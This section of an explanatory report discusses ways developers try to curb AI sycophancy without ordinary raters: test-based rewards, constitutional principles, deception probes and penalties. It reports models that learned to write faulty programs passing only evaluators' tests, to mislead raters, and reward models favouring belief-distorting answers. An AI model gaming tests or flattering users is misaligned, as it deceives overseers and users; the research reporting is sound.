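### Training with less help from ordinary raters

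The main reply to these concerns is that developers now use many other sources of feedback. Sharma and colleagues note that training often includes examples generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central.

In programming and mathematics, developers can reward a model for passing tests or producing a proof that software verifies. An eloquent explanation gets no reward if the program fails. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

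This is only as reliable as the tests. In the main programming experiment, the reward was also automatic, but it covered just the two simplest tests. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test its evaluator tried. And no test can show whether a user should apologise to a friend, which is the kind of question where flattery wins approval.

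Developers can use written principles where there is no test. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers according to a list of principles, and its judgements replace some human judgements. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods, because these avoid copying annotators' preferences directly. They did not measure this effect, and a model that earlier learned from human ratings may judge answers by the same preferences.

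Principles alone have not been enough to prevent sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it when the company released the April update. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that was more likely to distort a user's beliefs or judgement.

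A model could also point out possible mistakes before a person rates an answer. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on this kind of help has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need it most. They did test a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, such probes had almost perfectly detected models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment, which had learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

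Developers can also subtract points when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, and cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced it. But developers must reliably detect agreement, which is often only implied, and know that the belief is false. Where raters can't tell who is right, an automatic detector may not be able to either.

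Later models show that companies can reduce sycophancy, but not which method worked. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

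Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company was facing its strongest competition ever. His message linked to a list of goals, including increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.
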